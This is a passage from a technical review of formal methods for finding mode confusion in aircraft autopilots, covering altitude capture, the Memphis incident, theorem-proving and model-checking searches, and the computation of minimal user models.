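Here *v* is the vertical speed, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, and *N* is the strength of the levelling-off manoeuvre as a fraction of *g*. Doubling the rate of climb makes Capture begin four times as far from the target.

The pilot's task is to know at every moment whether the aircraft will eventually capture the set altitude. The specification classes must therefore distinguish an unlimited climb or descent from one that will end at that altitude.

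### Two settings behind the aircraft

Degani and Heymann explain the fault with illustrative round numbers. An aircraft is climbing from 5,000 feet to 9,000, and Capture begins at 7,000. At 8,500 feet the pilot receives a new clearance and turns the knob. The last two columns compare what the autopilot does with what a pilot would expect from the training manual.

| New setting | Position | Autopilot | Expectation from the manual |
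|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ft | ahead of the aircraft | captures 10,000 ft | capture |
| 8,000 ft | behind the aircraft, ahead of capture-start | descends and captures 8,000 ft | no capture |
| 6,000 ft | behind both | keeps climbing | no capture |

The two lower settings, 6,000 and 8,000 feet, are both behind the aircraft but have opposite results. The manual does not mention capture-start, and a careful reader can conclude from it that any setting behind the aircraft's current altitude cancels the capture. That is true for 6,000 feet but not for 8,000. With the 8,000-foot setting, the composite model reaches an error state because the machine is heading for a capture while the user model is in an unlimited climb.

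The 2000 analysis presented the fault differently, by combining five machine events into one called "move GCP", which meant that the pilot had changed the setting on the guidance control panel. From Capture, this event could lead to either outcome, which analysts call nondeterminism. The machine is still deterministic, but it looks nondeterministic to the pilot.

This mask was too coarse, since a pilot can see whether a new setting is above or below the aircraft. The 2002 user model has separate events for settings ahead of and behind the current altitude. The fault remains even with this distinction, which makes the later result more convincing. The 2000 analysis also found an ambiguity when a pilot turns the vertical speed wheel in one version of Hold Altitude. This ambiguity is probably less serious, as the pilot can compare the chosen direction with the altitude on the panel.

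The band between capture-start and the aircraft would often be narrower than the example suggests. Elsewhere in the paper, Degani and Heymann mention climbing to 9,000 feet at 2,500 feet per minute. If we assume the autopilot levels off gently, at 0.05 *g*, Capture would begin only about 540 feet below the target, at roughly 8,460 feet. A new setting of 8,000 feet would then be below capture-start, and the aircraft would keep climbing, as a reader of the manual would expect. That setting would fall inside the band only if the aircraft were climbing at more than about 3,400 feet per minute when Capture began. Controllers usually assign altitudes in whole thousands of feet, so on these assumptions the autopilot would seldom depart from the manual in an ordinary climb.

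When the aircraft did depart, it would go to the altitude the controller had assigned, which is what the pilot wanted. The greater danger is to a pilot who has seen this happen and concludes that the autopilot always captures a lower setting, because the next time the setting may be behind capture-start. The formal check treats every error state alike, whether the surprise is harmless or dangerous.

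### Why training alone cannot cure the fault

According to Degani and Heymann, pilots did not learn about capture-start from the manual, in ground school or during their first supervised flights on the aircraft. They call the condition "practically unknown", though they do not report a survey of pilots.

The obvious remedy is to add it to the manual. A pilot would then know that a setting ahead of capture-start is captured and a setting behind it is not. But to apply the rule he needs to know the capture-start altitude, and Degani and Heymann give three reasons why he can't reliably get it:

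- It varies, and the autopilot gives no preview of it.
- Capture engages automatically, so the pilot would have to watch for the change of mode and read the moving altitude scale at that instant.
- The display does not store the value, so a pilot who misses it cannot recover it.

The improved user model has separate transitions for settings ahead of capture-start and settings behind it. But when settings of both kinds are behind the aircraft, the interface masks the difference, so the pilot sees one event that could lead to either specification class. The training therefore leaves him unable to make a reliable prediction for 8,000 feet, where he would previously have made a wrong one.

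Training could still help. A pilot who knew that Capture usually begins within, say, a thousand feet of the target would know that a setting three thousand feet below the target was almost certainly too low to be captured. He could also treat the result of any change made during Capture as uncertain, watch the altimeter and be ready to take over. These habits would make the autopilot safer to use, but they would not let him do what the task requires, which is to know the outcome at every moment and under all conditions.

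Degani and Heymann therefore conclude that the interface has to change. One option is to display the capture-start altitude, which would leave the pilot to make the comparison mentally. Another is to add an indicator that shows whether the aircraft will capture the selected altitude. The indicator seems better because it displays exactly what the task requires. A manufacturer could also redesign the autopilot so that the same change of setting always has the same kind of result, but Degani and Heymann leave that question aside.

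### The Memphis incident

Pilots can report incidents to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System with some assurance of anonymity and some protection from legal action. Degani and colleagues searched its database and found several reports of pilots changing the altitude setting on this autopilot during Capture. They reprint one of the reports.

The aircraft was climbing to 27,000 feet and had just passed 26,500 when air traffic control at Memphis Center cleared it to descend to 24,000. The autopilot had already entered Capture mode. The first officer set 24,000 feet, but the aircraft kept climbing at about 300 feet per minute. There was no altitude warning, and neither pilot noticed the slow climb. At 28,500 feet the controller asked for their altitude, and the reporting pilot immediately began to descend. At 300 feet per minute, the climb from 27,000 to 28,500 feet would have taken five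 minutes.

The report supports one transition in the machine model, from Capture to an unlimited climb when the new setting is behind capture-start. The report does not include the capture-start altitude, but the new setting was almost certainly behind it. That setting, 24,000 feet, was 3,000 feet below the original target, and for Capture to begin that early at 0.05 *g*, the aircraft would have had to be climbing at nearly 6,000 feet per minute. The incident also shows that a crew can overlook the unlimited climb for several minutes even when the altitude and the mode are on display.

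The evidence for the opposite outcome, in which the aircraft captures a setting that is behind it, comes from the simulator sessions, not from this case. This case also does not show that the hidden value misled the crew. The new setting was behind the aircraft, so a pilot who had deduced the manual's rule would have correctly expected the autopilot to cancel the capture, which means the user model and the machine model agree here.

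The crew may not have known the rule, may have forgotten it, or may have assumed that the aircraft would follow the new setting. The reporting pilot correctly explained that selecting 24,000 feet "disarmed the altitude capture", but he wrote this after the event. The incident is good evidence for the analysis's claim that this autopilot can cancel a capture without the crew noticing, but not for its claim that pilots cannot always predict when it will. Degani and colleagues go further in their conclusion, writing that "many pilot incident reports" document such ambiguities. Several reports about changes made during Capture do not establish that, and the one they reprint is consistent with the manual.

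### Limits of the method

The part of the autopilot that Degani and Heymann modelled was small enough to analyse by hand. They say that larger systems would need suitable software, which would not have to construct the whole composite model explicitly, but they do not address the computation. Bolton and colleagues note that this kind of analysis scales less well than checking an interface alone, because it needs a model of the operator's understanding as well as of the machine. Most published examples have been fairly simple.

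The method also handles only discrete events. Degani and Heymann leave open how to extend it to timed and hybrid systems, in which quantities such as speed and altitude change continuously. In the autopilot model, "ahead of capture-start" is only the name of an event. The model can show that the distinction matters, but not how often it would matter in a real climb. Later work on an Airbus speed protection system included the aircraft's continuous motion in the analysis.

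Some surprises involve no disagreement between the models. In Change Level, a pilot can set an altitude ahead of the aircraft or behind it and be sure that the aircraft will level off there. Once the autopilot has switched itself from Change Level to Capture, the same action puts it into Vertical Speed, and the aircraft is no longer certain to level off at the new altitude. Degani and colleagues find no formal discrepancy in the change of mode, because the training material covers it, but they think it could still surprise a pilot. A pilot who has just changed the altitude safely in Change Level has to notice that the autopilot has since changed modes, and the method assumes that pilots always notice.

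Bolton and colleagues cite the cognitive scientist Donald Norman, who observed that people's mental models are incomplete, unstable and hard to "run" in their heads. The user model taken from the manual is unusually complete by comparison. Degani and colleagues included some transitions that the manual does not state explicitly and that only a careful reader would deduce. The failure of such a model is strong evidence of a fault, because even a pilot who remembered everything in the manual would have been wrong about the setting of 8,000 feet.

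## A flight guidance system checked for error-prone design features

Rushby, and Degani and Heymann, had to write down what a pilot expects before they could search for surprises. Another approach is to take a list of design features that have misled operators and search the machine's specification for each one, without modelling the pilot. This approach assumes that some features are more likely to cause mode confusion than others. Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl trace that premise to Sarter and Woods's studies of pilots in *Mode Confusion Analysis of a Flight Guidance System Using Formal Methods* (2003).

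Nancy Leveson, a specialist in software safety, drew up such a list with colleagues in 1997, dividing it into six categories. *Detecting Mode Confusion Through Formal Modeling and Analysis* (Miller and Potts, 1999) analyses a business-jet autopilot that provides several of the cockpit examples below.

- *Ambiguous interfaces*: one wheel sets the aircraft's pitch angle in one mode and its vertical speed in another.
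- *Inconsistent behaviour*: the Airbus A330 that crashed at Toulouse in 1994 had pitch protection in every autopilot mode except the one for acquiring an altitude.
- *Indirect mode transitions*: the MD-88 autopilot switches itself to ALT CAP near the target altitude.
- *Operator authority limits*: a pilot cannot turn off the display of active modes while the autopilot is engaged.
- *Unintended side effects*: on the A320 that crashed at Bangalore, selecting a lower altitude also changed the descent mode.
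- *Missing feedback*: two different armed modes put the same text on the main flight display.

### A descent that stops by itself

In *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues, working in Leveson's group at MIT, examined some of these categories. They modelled how a flight management system handles a descent, basing the model partly on the pilot's guide to the MD-11 airliner and inventing much of the rest.

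In one example, the aircraft follows a planned path down towards an altitude where a speed limit begins to apply. If the aircraft is still too fast 750 feet above that altitude, the system makes the altitude its new target and stops the descent. The aircraft resumes its descent once its speed is 3 knots below the limit. This is an indirect mode transition because it depends only on speed and altitude, not on a pilot command.

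The example also lacks feedback. The mode display doesn't change when the descent stops or resumes. The pilot sees only a message about the speed limit, which appears on the flight computer's keyboard unit and later disappears. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the pilot has no way to know that the mode has changed, but a pilot who had learnt what the message implies could work it out. They propose announcing when the descent stops and resumes, which would make the transition easier to notice without removing it.

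The same descent contains an inconsistency, because the display has two messages that look like instructions but only one requires the pilot to act. When the aircraft is more than 5 knots too fast, the display reads "ADD DRAG", and the pilot has to extend the speed brakes. When it is more than 5 knots too slow, the display reads "REDUCE DRAG", but the pilot need not do anything. If the speed falls to 10 knots below the target, the system adds thrust itself.

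### Asking for a proof that must fail

Rodriguez and colleagues found these features by looking at diagrams. A team from NASA's Langley Research Center and the avionics manufacturer Rockwell Collins wanted software to search for them.

The study examined a flight guidance system, which compares the aircraft's position, speed and attitude with what the crew has asked for and computes the pitch and roll commands that would remove the difference. The autopilot carries out these commands when engaged. A display called the flight director shows them to the pilots, along with the active modes. Rockwell Collins had written the specification as a test case, describing a system for a small jet or commuter aircraft. It is a simplified composite of several real systems, and no aircraft uses it.

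The team modelled only the mode logic, the part of the system that determines which modes are active. Lateral modes turn the aircraft and vertical modes control its climb or descent. While the flight director is on, exactly one mode of each kind is active. If a pilot switches off an active mode, the default mode of that kind takes over, which is Roll for lateral modes and Pitch for vertical modes.

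Butler, Miller and colleagues, in *A Formal Methods Approach to the Analysis of Mode Confusion*, described interim results in 1998. They built an executable model in a design tool called ObjecTime, connected it to a mock-up of the cockpit, and translated it by hand into the language of PVS, a theorem prover from SRI International. They then asked PVS to prove that there were no indirect mode transitions:

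for every valid state *s* and event *e*, if *e* is not a crew input, then *e* does not change the mode.

They expected the proof to fail. PVS breaks a claim into smaller goals, and a goal that it cannot prove describes a situation in which the claim may be false. One such goal described an aircraft exceeding its maximum speed with the flight director off. This event turns the flight director on and activates Roll and Pitch. (Pitch was a stand-in for another mode that the team had not yet modelled.)

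Another example from Butler and colleagues shows how easily such a check can go wrong. They wanted to find ignored inputs, which they defined as crew actions that change no mode. But the formula they printed states that crew inputs never change a mode, so the failed goals would be inputs that do change one. Their text describes a pilot turning the pitch wheel in Roll and Pitch modes with no effect, but the printed output has the aircraft in Navigation and Vertical Speed modes. In the 1999 version of the model, turning the wheel in Vertical Speed does change the mode, so the output probably shows an input that took effect.

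### Seven ignored inputs

The 1999 PVS model has four lateral modes, three vertical modes and fourteen events. Miller and Potts don't give the number of states, but their definitions allow 6,144 combinations of settings. Only 292 of these meet their definition of a valid state, which requires that the autopilot be engaged only if the flight director is on, and that one lateral and one vertical mode be active exactly when the flight director is on. They proved that every event in a valid state leads to a valid state. Since the system starts in a valid state, it always stays in one, so the later searches could ignore the other combinations.

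The researchers looked for ignored inputs by trying to prove that every crew input in a valid state changes some mode. They found seven exceptions from the proof goals that failed. "Go Around" in the table is a mode for abandoning a landing, and the Sync button is one way to cancel it.

| Crew input | When it changes no mode |
|---|---|
| Engage the autopilot | outside Go Around |
| Press the Go Around switch | already in Go Around |
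| Press Sync | outside Go Around |
| Press Sync | flight director off |
| Release Sync | always |
| Turn the pitch wheel | flight director off |
| Turn the pitch wheel | in Pitch mode |

Miller and Potts added the seven exceptions to the claim. PVS then proved the new version in a little over a minute, which meant that the model contained no other exceptions.

Few of the seven look dangerous. Engaging the autopilot does have an effect, and it is on the list only because the formula for a mode change covers the flight director and the flight modes but not the autopilot. Turning the wheel in Pitch mode sets a new pitch angle, which is its intended function. Pressing Sync with the flight director off is just one case of pressing it outside Go Around.

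The list also wrongly omits turning the wheel in Vertical Speed mode. According to the specification, this input sets a new vertical speed without changing the mode. The unfinished PVS model switched to Pitch instead, as Miller and Potts acknowledge, so the search did not count the input as ignored.

The same method found three indirect mode transitions. The first is the overspeed event that Butler and colleagues had found. The second occurs when Navigation mode has been armed for a minimum time and moves from one internal waiting state to the next. Miller and Potts say that a crew could hardly detect this and that it probably shouldn't count as a mode change. The third occurs when the aircraft captures the radio signal that Navigation mode was waiting for, which is what a pilot intends when arming the mode.

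Inconsistent behaviour was harder to formalise. Miller and Potts did not have a general definition, so they tested particular patterns, such as whether a button always works as a toggle. They proved that pressing the heading button activates Heading mode if the mode is inactive and deactivates it if the mode is active. The navigation and vertical speed buttons passed the same test.

Miller and Potts found their most interesting inconsistency when they drew the system's lateral and vertical landing-approach modes side by side. Either mode can be armed to wait for a radio signal. The lateral mode already steers the aircraft while it is armed, so choosing another lateral mode cancels it. The vertical mode does not control the aircraft while it is armed, and the pilot can change the active vertical mode without cancelling the armed one. Reviewers had missed this difference in several inspections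 of the written specification, but it was obvious in the diagram.

The PVS model did not yet include approach mode or the mode for selecting an altitude, because these interact with other modes in complicated ways. This is a serious gap, since Miller and Potts cite an MIT study of 184 incidents involving mode awareness in which 74 per cent of the errors concerned vertical navigation.

### Twenty-one ways into Roll mode

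The version that Joshi and colleagues analysed in 2003 had five lateral and six vertical modes, including the approach and altitude selection modes. It was written in the specification language RSML-e, and a group at the University of Minnesota wrote programs that translated it into PVS and into NuSMV, a successor to the model checker SMV. The programs replaced the hand translation that had left Miller and Potts unsure whether what they proved in PVS was also true of their executable model.

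Sarter and Woods had found that most mode difficulties arise in unusual, time-critical situations, so a committee of engineers, pilots and human-factors specialists chose three "off-normal" modes to examine. They included Roll, a default mode, because pilots never select it directly and the system can enter it in many ways.

Joshi and colleagues began with nineteen known ways of entering Roll and tried to prove that each one worked. This often revealed exceptions. For example, pressing the "flight level change" button while the mode display is off should lead to Roll, but if either pilot presses the heading button at the same moment, the system enters Heading mode. After correcting the list, they tried to prove that it was complete:

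if Roll was not selected before, and none of the known ways has just occurred, then Roll is not selected now.

The proof failed and revealed two more ways, bringing the total to twenty-one. None was surprising in retrospect, but people who knew the specification well had not been able to list them all.

NuSMV is largely automatic, but it produces one counterexample at a time. The analyst adds each one to the claim as an exception, runs the search again, and has to notice when several counterexamples share a cause. PVS shows all the unproved goals together, which helps a skilled user spot a shared cause, but it usually took more effort. Joshi and colleagues were surprised to find that finished PVS proofs often ran faster than the same checks in NuSMV.

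### Finding modes that nobody named

These studies all started with modes that designers had already named. In *Automatic critiques of interface modes*, Gow, Thimbleby and Cairns describe an algorithm that finds modes using only the state machine. They define a mode as a set of states in which the interface behaves in a particular way, so a device can be in several modes at once. An *indicator mode* is a set of states with the same feedback, such as a lit lamp. An *action mode* is a set of states in which some combination of actions has a consistent effect.

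The algorithm represents each button as a matrix of ones and zeros. Each row represents a state, and the 1 in that row marks the state the button leads to. Multiplying two matrices gives the effect of pressing one button and then the other. The program computes the matrices for button sequences up to a length the designer chooses and compares them row by row. The states whose rows agree form an action mode.

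Three lateral modes from Miller and Potts's system make a small example. The table gives the effect of the heading button.

| Active mode | After one press | After two presses |
|---|---|---|
| Roll | Heading | Roll |
| Heading | Roll | Heading |
| Navigation | Heading | Roll |

With the columns in the order Roll, Heading, Navigation, the button's matrix *H* and its square are

*H* = [0 1 0; 1 0 0; 0 1 0] and *H*² = [1 0 0; 0 1 0; 1 0 0].

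The matrix for doing nothing is [1 0 0; 0 1 0; 0 0 1]. It matches *H*² in the first two rows, so Roll and Heading form an action mode in which a second press undoes the first. This fails in Navigation, where the system follows a radio signal. If a pilot presses the heading button by mistake and presses it again to undo this, the system ends up in Roll instead of returning to Navigation. Miller and Potts's toggle test could not detect this problem because it checked only whether Heading mode went on or off.

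The program then looks for rules that almost hold. It reports an inconsistency between modes *A* and *B* if some states of *A* lie outside *B* but

|*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A*| ≥ *ρ*,

where *ρ* is a threshold close to 1. Suppose a lamp is lit in 20 states, and the cancel button returns the user to the main menu in 19 of them. The proportion is 0.95, so a designer who has set *ρ* to 0.9 gets a report. The reasoning is that users will learn the rule from the 19 states and be caught out by the other one. If the rule held in only half the states, they would probably never learn it.

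This reintroduces a crude theory of the user, in which people learn whatever is true of most states. But people spend much more time in some states than in others, so Gow and colleagues suggest weighting the states. In the heading button example, the undo rule holds in two states out of three, so a threshold of 0.9 would miss it. A pilot who spent most of a flight in Roll and Heading might learn the rule anyway.

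The computation needed for the search grows exponentially with the length of the sequences. A system with fourteen events has 196 possible sequences of two and 38,416 of four, although the program skips many that it can derive from shorter ones. The program can also return more modes than anyone could review, so the designer has to set a minimum size or pick out the useful ones. Gow and colleagues had built a prototype but had not yet evaluated the method.

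### Features or expectations

Searching for error-prone design features takes relatively little work, because it can use a specification the manufacturer already has and doesn't require anyone to guess what pilots believe. The need for such guesses was the main objection to Rushby's analysis of the MD-88. The same claims can also be checked again whenever the design changes. Miller and Potts reran all their proofs after every change to the model. More often than not at least one failed, and they had to find out whether the model or the claim was wrong.

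But these searches cannot show which of the features they find will surprise anyone. Miller and Potts, and Joshi and colleagues, leave that judgment to pilots and human-factors specialists, and they report no experiment in which pilots encountered the flagged features. Some features also exist for good reasons. The flight director switch normally turns the whole display on and off when the autopilot is disengaged, but it only hides the guidance cues when the autopilot is engaged. This apparent inconsistency exists because aviation regulations require the display to show the modes whenever the autopilot is engaged.

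A user model can distinguish between designs better than a search for indirect mode transitions can. Such a search would flag the MD-88's switch to ALT CAP both before and after Leveson and Palmer's repair. Rushby's user model distinguished the two designs because the switch disarmed the capture only in the original.

On the other hand, comparing a system with a user model taken from its manual can miss an error-prone feature if the manual documents it. That is why Degani and Heymann's comparison found no fault in their airliner's automatic switch from Change Level to Capture. A search for indirect mode transitions would have flagged the switch immediately.

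Leveson's own group came to use both approaches. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, the study by Leveson and Palmer had shown that identifying such errors required a simple model of the operator's view as well as a formal specification of the software. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore built a user model from the pilot's guide and other sources and compared it with their specification. The two gave different conditions for moving from cruise to early descent. Searching the specification alone could not have revealed this difference, because the conflicting condition was in the pilot's guide.

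## A NASA autopilot prototype and the smallest adequate user model

Rushby, Degani and Heymann, and Rodriguez and colleagues started with a user model and looked for places where it did not match the machine. An analyst can also start with a machine and a task, and compute the simplest user model that is good enough. Heymann and Degani proposed a formal procedure for this in *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces*. The procedure determines what information a display and a manual must contain, and leaves the look of the display to the designer.

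Researchers at the Université catholique de Louvain in Belgium and NASA's Ames Research Center later generalised the idea, wrote software for it, and applied it to a prototype autopilot based on the Boeing 777's.

### Which states an operator may confuse

Each state of the user model stands for a group of machine states that the operator does not need to tell apart. To find the groups, the procedure first identifies the pairs of machine states that have to stay separate:

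1. Mark every pair whose members belong to different specification classes.
2. Mark a pair if an event that is possible in both states leads to a pair already marked.
3. Repeat step 2 until it marks no more pairs.

The unmarked pairs are compatible. An event that is possible in only one of two states does not make them incompatible, because the user model can follow that event if it occurs. The analyst then looks for the smallest collection of groups that covers every machine state. The states in a group must all be compatible with one another, and each visible event must lead from one group into only one group. An unobserved event must not take the machine out of its group, because the operator would not know it had left.

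One example is the simplified version of Degani and Heymann's five-state machine, in which the operator needs to know only whether the machine is in state 4. Its transitions are δ (1→2, 2→3, 3→1), α (1→4, 5→2), β (2→4), γ (2→5, 4→1) and the unobserved μ (2→3).

Step 1 marks every pair that includes state 4. Step 2 marks one more pair, states 1 and 5, because α takes one of them to state 4 and the other to state 2. States 1, 4 and 5 are therefore mutually incompatible, so an adequate user model needs at least three states.

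States 2 and 3 are compatible with both 1 and 5. They can share a group with 1 alone, or they can belong to two overlapping groups, one with 1 and one with 5. This gives two different user models:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| State P stands for | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 |
| State Q stands for | 5 | 2, 3 or 5 |
| State R stands for | 4 | 4 |
| From Q, event α leads to | P | Q |
| Number of transitions | 6 | 9 |

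The first is the model that replaced the faulty one with states A, B and C. Like the first, the second has no reachable error state or blocking state, and neither model can be made smaller. The smallest model is not unique here because compatibility is not transitive. State 1 is compatible with 2, and 2 with 5, but 1 is not compatible with 5. A designer would presumably choose the first model because it has fewer transitions to learn, but the number of states gives no reason to prefer it.

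### Commands, observations and full control

Both models still let the operator expect β when the machine cannot perform it. This is harmless if the machine triggers β, as with a warning light, but if the operator triggers β by pressing a button, he may get no response.

Combéfis and Pecheur (2009), in *A Bisimulation-Based Approach to the Analysis of Human-Computer Interaction*, make this distinction part of the model. They divide a machine's events into three kinds:

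- *Commands* are events that the operator triggers.
- *Observations* are events that the machine triggers and the operator notices.
- *Internal actions* are events that the operator neither triggers nor notices.

Their main example, taken from Heymann and Degani, is the semi-automatic transmission of a large vehicle. It has three levels, LOW, MEDIUM and HIGH, with three, two and three gears respectively. The driver changes level by pushing a lever up or pulling it down, and these actions are commands. Within a level, the transmission changes gear by itself. The driver can hear the engine speed change, so these shifts, "up" and "down", are observations.

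Pushing the lever up leads to MEDIUM from the first or second gear of LOW but to HIGH from the third, so a driver who remembers only that the transmission is in LOW cannot predict which level will come next.

A user model allows full control of a machine if the operator always knows exactly which commands are possible and is prepared for every observation that could occur. Let *C*(*m*) and *O*(*m*) be the commands and observations possible when the machine is in state *m*, including any that become possible after internal actions. Let *C*(*u*) and *O*(*u*) be those that the user model allows in state *u*. Full control requires that for every sequence of commands and observations that can take the machine to *m* and the user model to *u*,

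*C*(*m*) = *C*(*u*) and *O*(*m*) ⊆ *O*(*u*).

The user model must have the same commands as the machine because the operator chooses what to command. If the model leaves a command out, the operator cannot use part of the machine, and if it includes one that does not work, the operator may rely on it. But the model may allow more observations than the machine can produce.

A model checker can test this by running the two models together and searching for a pair of states that breaks either condition. For example, if a driver's user model has one state per level, a push from LOW can leave the machine in MEDIUM and the user model in HIGH. The lever can go up again from MEDIUM but not from HIGH, so the two states allow different sets of commands.

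Full control concerns what the operator can do next and does not require him to know the current mode. Combéfis and Pecheur therefore also require the mode in the user model to always match the machine's mode. Degani and Heymann's check amounts to this mode condition with every event treated as an observation. An error state violates the mode condition, and a blocking state is one where the machine can do something outside *O*(*u*).

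### Machines that nobody could learn to control

For some machines no user model allows full control. The five-state machine is one of these if its visible events are all commands. After δ the machine is in state 2, where β works, unless the unobserved event has already moved it to state 3, where β does not. The operator sees the same thing in both cases, so a user model would have to both include β and leave it out after δ.

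Combéfis and Pecheur state the general condition. Two machine states are equivalent for control if they have the same commands, and if every command and every observation they share leads from them to equivalent states. Internal actions must also preserve the equivalence. A machine is *full-control deterministic* if any two states it could be in after the same visible events are equivalent.

Some uncertainty is therefore acceptable. Suppose a command can have two outcomes, one followed by a green light and the other by a red light. The operator does not know which light will come, but he has no decision to make until he sees it. If the two outcomes accepted different commands, he would have to guess which command the machine would accept. Combéfis and Pecheur prove that every machine that meets the condition has a full-control user model, and Combéfis (2013), in *A Formal Framework for the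 Analysis of Human-Machine Interactions*, adds that no other machine has one.

The version of the condition that includes modes explains why training could not fix the fault Degani and Heymann found in the airliner they studied. The same visible event could have two outcomes that the pilot needed to tell apart. Degani and Heymann had to argue this from the details of that autopilot, but a program can test the condition on any machine model.

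### Splitting groups and asking a teacher

Combéfis and Pecheur's algorithm for computing the user model starts with as few groups as possible and splits them only when it has to. On the transmission it works like this:

| Reason for the grouping | Groups |
|---|---|
| States with the same commands start together | the three LOW gears; the two MEDIUM gears; the three HIGH gears |
| Pushing the lever up leads to MEDIUM from low-1 and low-2, and to HIGH from low-3 | low-3 splits off |
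| "Up" leads from low-1 to low-2, and from low-2 to low-3, which is now in another group | low-1 and low-2 split |

No further splits are necessary, so the eight machine states reduce to five. The driver has to keep track of all three LOW gears, although the lever does the same thing in the first two, because otherwise he would not know when he had reached the third. He can ignore the gears in MEDIUM and HIGH.

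Combéfis and Pecheur also tried the algorithm on an air conditioner, which they modelled from its user manual. The algorithm reduced the model from 154 states to 27. The operator can ignore the fan speed, the air swing and whether the machine is currently cooling, but he needs to know the temperature setting, because the "up" command is unavailable at the highest setting and "down" is unavailable at the lowest.

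In the theory behind their algorithm, Combéfis and Pecheur treat "equivalent for control" as an equivalence relation, which would make the final grouping unique. But their definition allows one state to lack an observation that the other has, and this reintroduces the difficulty with Heymann and Degani's groups. For example, three states might have the same commands but differ in how a lamp behaves. In the first, the lamp can light up, after which only "stop" works. In the second, it never lights. In the third, it can light up, after which only "start" works. The second state can merge with either of the others, but the first and third cannot merge with each other. The algorithm still produces a user model that allows full control, but the model's size may depend on which group such states are merged into. Combéfis's thesis uses the more accurate term "full-control compatibility".

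The other algorithm learns the user model by asking questions. It is a variant of L\*, a standard method for reconstructing a state machine from answers about which sequences of events it accepts. One program, the learner, proposes sequences. Another program, the teacher, looks each one up in the machine model and replies that it must, may or cannot be part of the user model. For a transmission that starts in low-1, the answers include these:

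| Sequence | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| push up, push up | must | the lever goes to MEDIUM and then to HIGH |
| "up", "up", push up, push up | cannot | the first push leads to HIGH, where the lever goes no further |
| "down" | may | the machine cannot shift down from low-1, but expecting it does no harm |

From the first two answers, the learner infers that low-1 and the state after two upward shifts are different, because two pushes are possible from only one of them. Once it has enough answers, the learner proposes a complete user model. The teacher checks the proposal against the machine and, if it fails, returns a counterexample that the learner uses to ask better questions.

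When the answer is "may", the learner can include the sequence or omit it, whichever gives the smaller model. If the program runs out of time or memory, the part it has built is still usable. Combéfis's thesis adds a third algorithm, which builds a machine with these three kinds of answer directly from the machine model and then reduces it.

### The autopilot in ADEPT

ADEPT, a tool developed at NASA Ames, lets designers try out an automated system at an early stage. The designer draws a control panel and describes the system's behaviour in logic tables, where each column gives a set of conditions and the changes that follow when they hold. ADEPT turns the panel and tables into a program the designer can run.

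*State Event Models for the Formal Analysis of Human-Machine Interactions* (Combéfis, Giannakopoulou and Pecheur, 2014) applies its method to an ADEPT model of part of the Boeing 777 autopilot. The model had 38 tables covering lateral control, vertical control and airspeed. Some interpreted the pilot's actions, some updated the autopilot's state, and some updated the display. The analysis concentrated on the tables that updated the state.

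The first obstacle was that the two kinds of model defined a state differently. In the Louvain framework, a state is defined only by the events that are possible in it. The NASA designers thought of a state as a set of values, such as the target speed and the current mode, some of which appear on the display. A pilot learns a good deal by reading the displayed values, but a model made only of events has no natural place for them.

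Combéfis and colleagues therefore gave each machine state an observable value, *v*, which stands for everything the operator could read from the display in that state. In the user model, each transition now has a condition attached, so that a rule can take the form "when the display shows *v*, this command leads there". To reuse their existing algorithms, they replaced each transition

*s* → *t* on event *α*

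with two transitions,

*s* → *s*ᵥ on reading *v*, then *s*ᵥ → *t* on event *α*.

Combéfis proved that a user model allows full control of the original machine exactly when the expanded user model allows full control of the expanded machine.

This translation assumes that the pilot reads the display before every visible event and that no internal action can occur between the reading and the event. Rushby's test of a light on the MD-88 autopilot had the same weakness. Combéfis and colleagues acknowledge that they do not model an operator who gets distracted and misses an observation.

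The extension let them translate the tables automatically, which would have been hard to do reliably by hand. But the full model had many variables, each with a wide range of possible values, which produced too many combinations to analyse. So they replaced the unlimited ranges of data with small sets of values and analysed a few tables at a time.

One of the resulting models had 7,680 states and 66,242 transitions. Of these, 57,545 were commands, 8,697 were internal actions, and none were observations. A pilot could therefore notice what this part of the autopilot did by itself only by reading the display. The smallest adequate user model had 25 states and 180 transitions.

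The analysis also found a possible mode confusion in the table that governs airspeed. In ADEPT, this part of the autopilot has four output states, which maintain the target airspeed, capture it, protect it, or hold the current airspeed. Combéfis and colleagues treated these states as modes and tried to generate a user model. The algorithm failed and produced a sequence of events showing that the machine did not meet the condition for such a model to exist. They traced the sequence back through the tables by hand and found the faulty behaviour.

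The paper does not describe the sequence or what a pilot would have seen. The fault was in the logic of a prototype, so it is not evidence of a problem in the Boeing 777. The method is still useful to a designer, because it found the fault without anyone having to write down a pilot's expectations. But an analysis that takes a few tables at a time can miss faults that arise from interactions between tables.

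### Mode confusion as a failed specification

Jan Bredereke and Axel Lankenau of the University of Bremen based a related definition of mode confusion on the software engineering principle that an implementation is correct if it behaves as its specification requires. In *A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion* (2002), they treat the user's expectations as the specification and the machine, as the user perceives it, as the implementation. They developed the definition for shared-control systems, which a person and an automatic controller steer together.

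They use CSP, a notation that describes a process by the events it can perform. A *trace* is a sequence of events that the process can perform. A *failure* is a pair (*s*, *X*), in which *s* is a trace and *X* is a set of events that the process may refuse after *s*. A process *P* refines a specification *S* if

traces(*P*) ⊆ traces(*S*) and failures(*P*) ⊆ failures(*S*).

If the machine refines the user's expectations, it never does anything the user considers impossible and never refuses anything he counts on. In Bredereke and Lankenau's telephone example, a caller who has just dialled expects either a ringing tone or an engaged tone, without knowing which, and does not expect his own telephone to ring.

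A telephone that stayed silent after dialling would satisfy full control if it accepted the right commands, because full control allows the user to expect observations that never come. It would fail the refinement test, because the caller expects to hear one of the two tones. Refinement is therefore the better test for surprises in which an expected event does not happen, as when the MD-88 captain waited for his aircraft to level off.

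Bettina Buth, also at Bremen, had already applied refinement to the MD-88. Rushby had put the autopilot and the pilot's belief into a single set of rules for Murphi. According to Bredereke and Lankenau's longer paper, *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions* (2004), Buth wrote them as separate CSP processes and compared them with the refinement checker FDR. She concluded that this approach was better, and Rushby came to agree that the two descriptions should be separate.

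Buth required each process to refine the other, which makes them equivalent. Bredereke and Lankenau consider this too strict, because a caller who knows that he cannot predict the tone is not surprised by either tone, even if the telephone follows a fixed rule. The two suspect that other researchers required equivalence because few tools could check anything weaker. They concede that a user may lose track of many possibilities, but they treat this as a separate problem from having a wrong model.

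### From events in the world to events perceived

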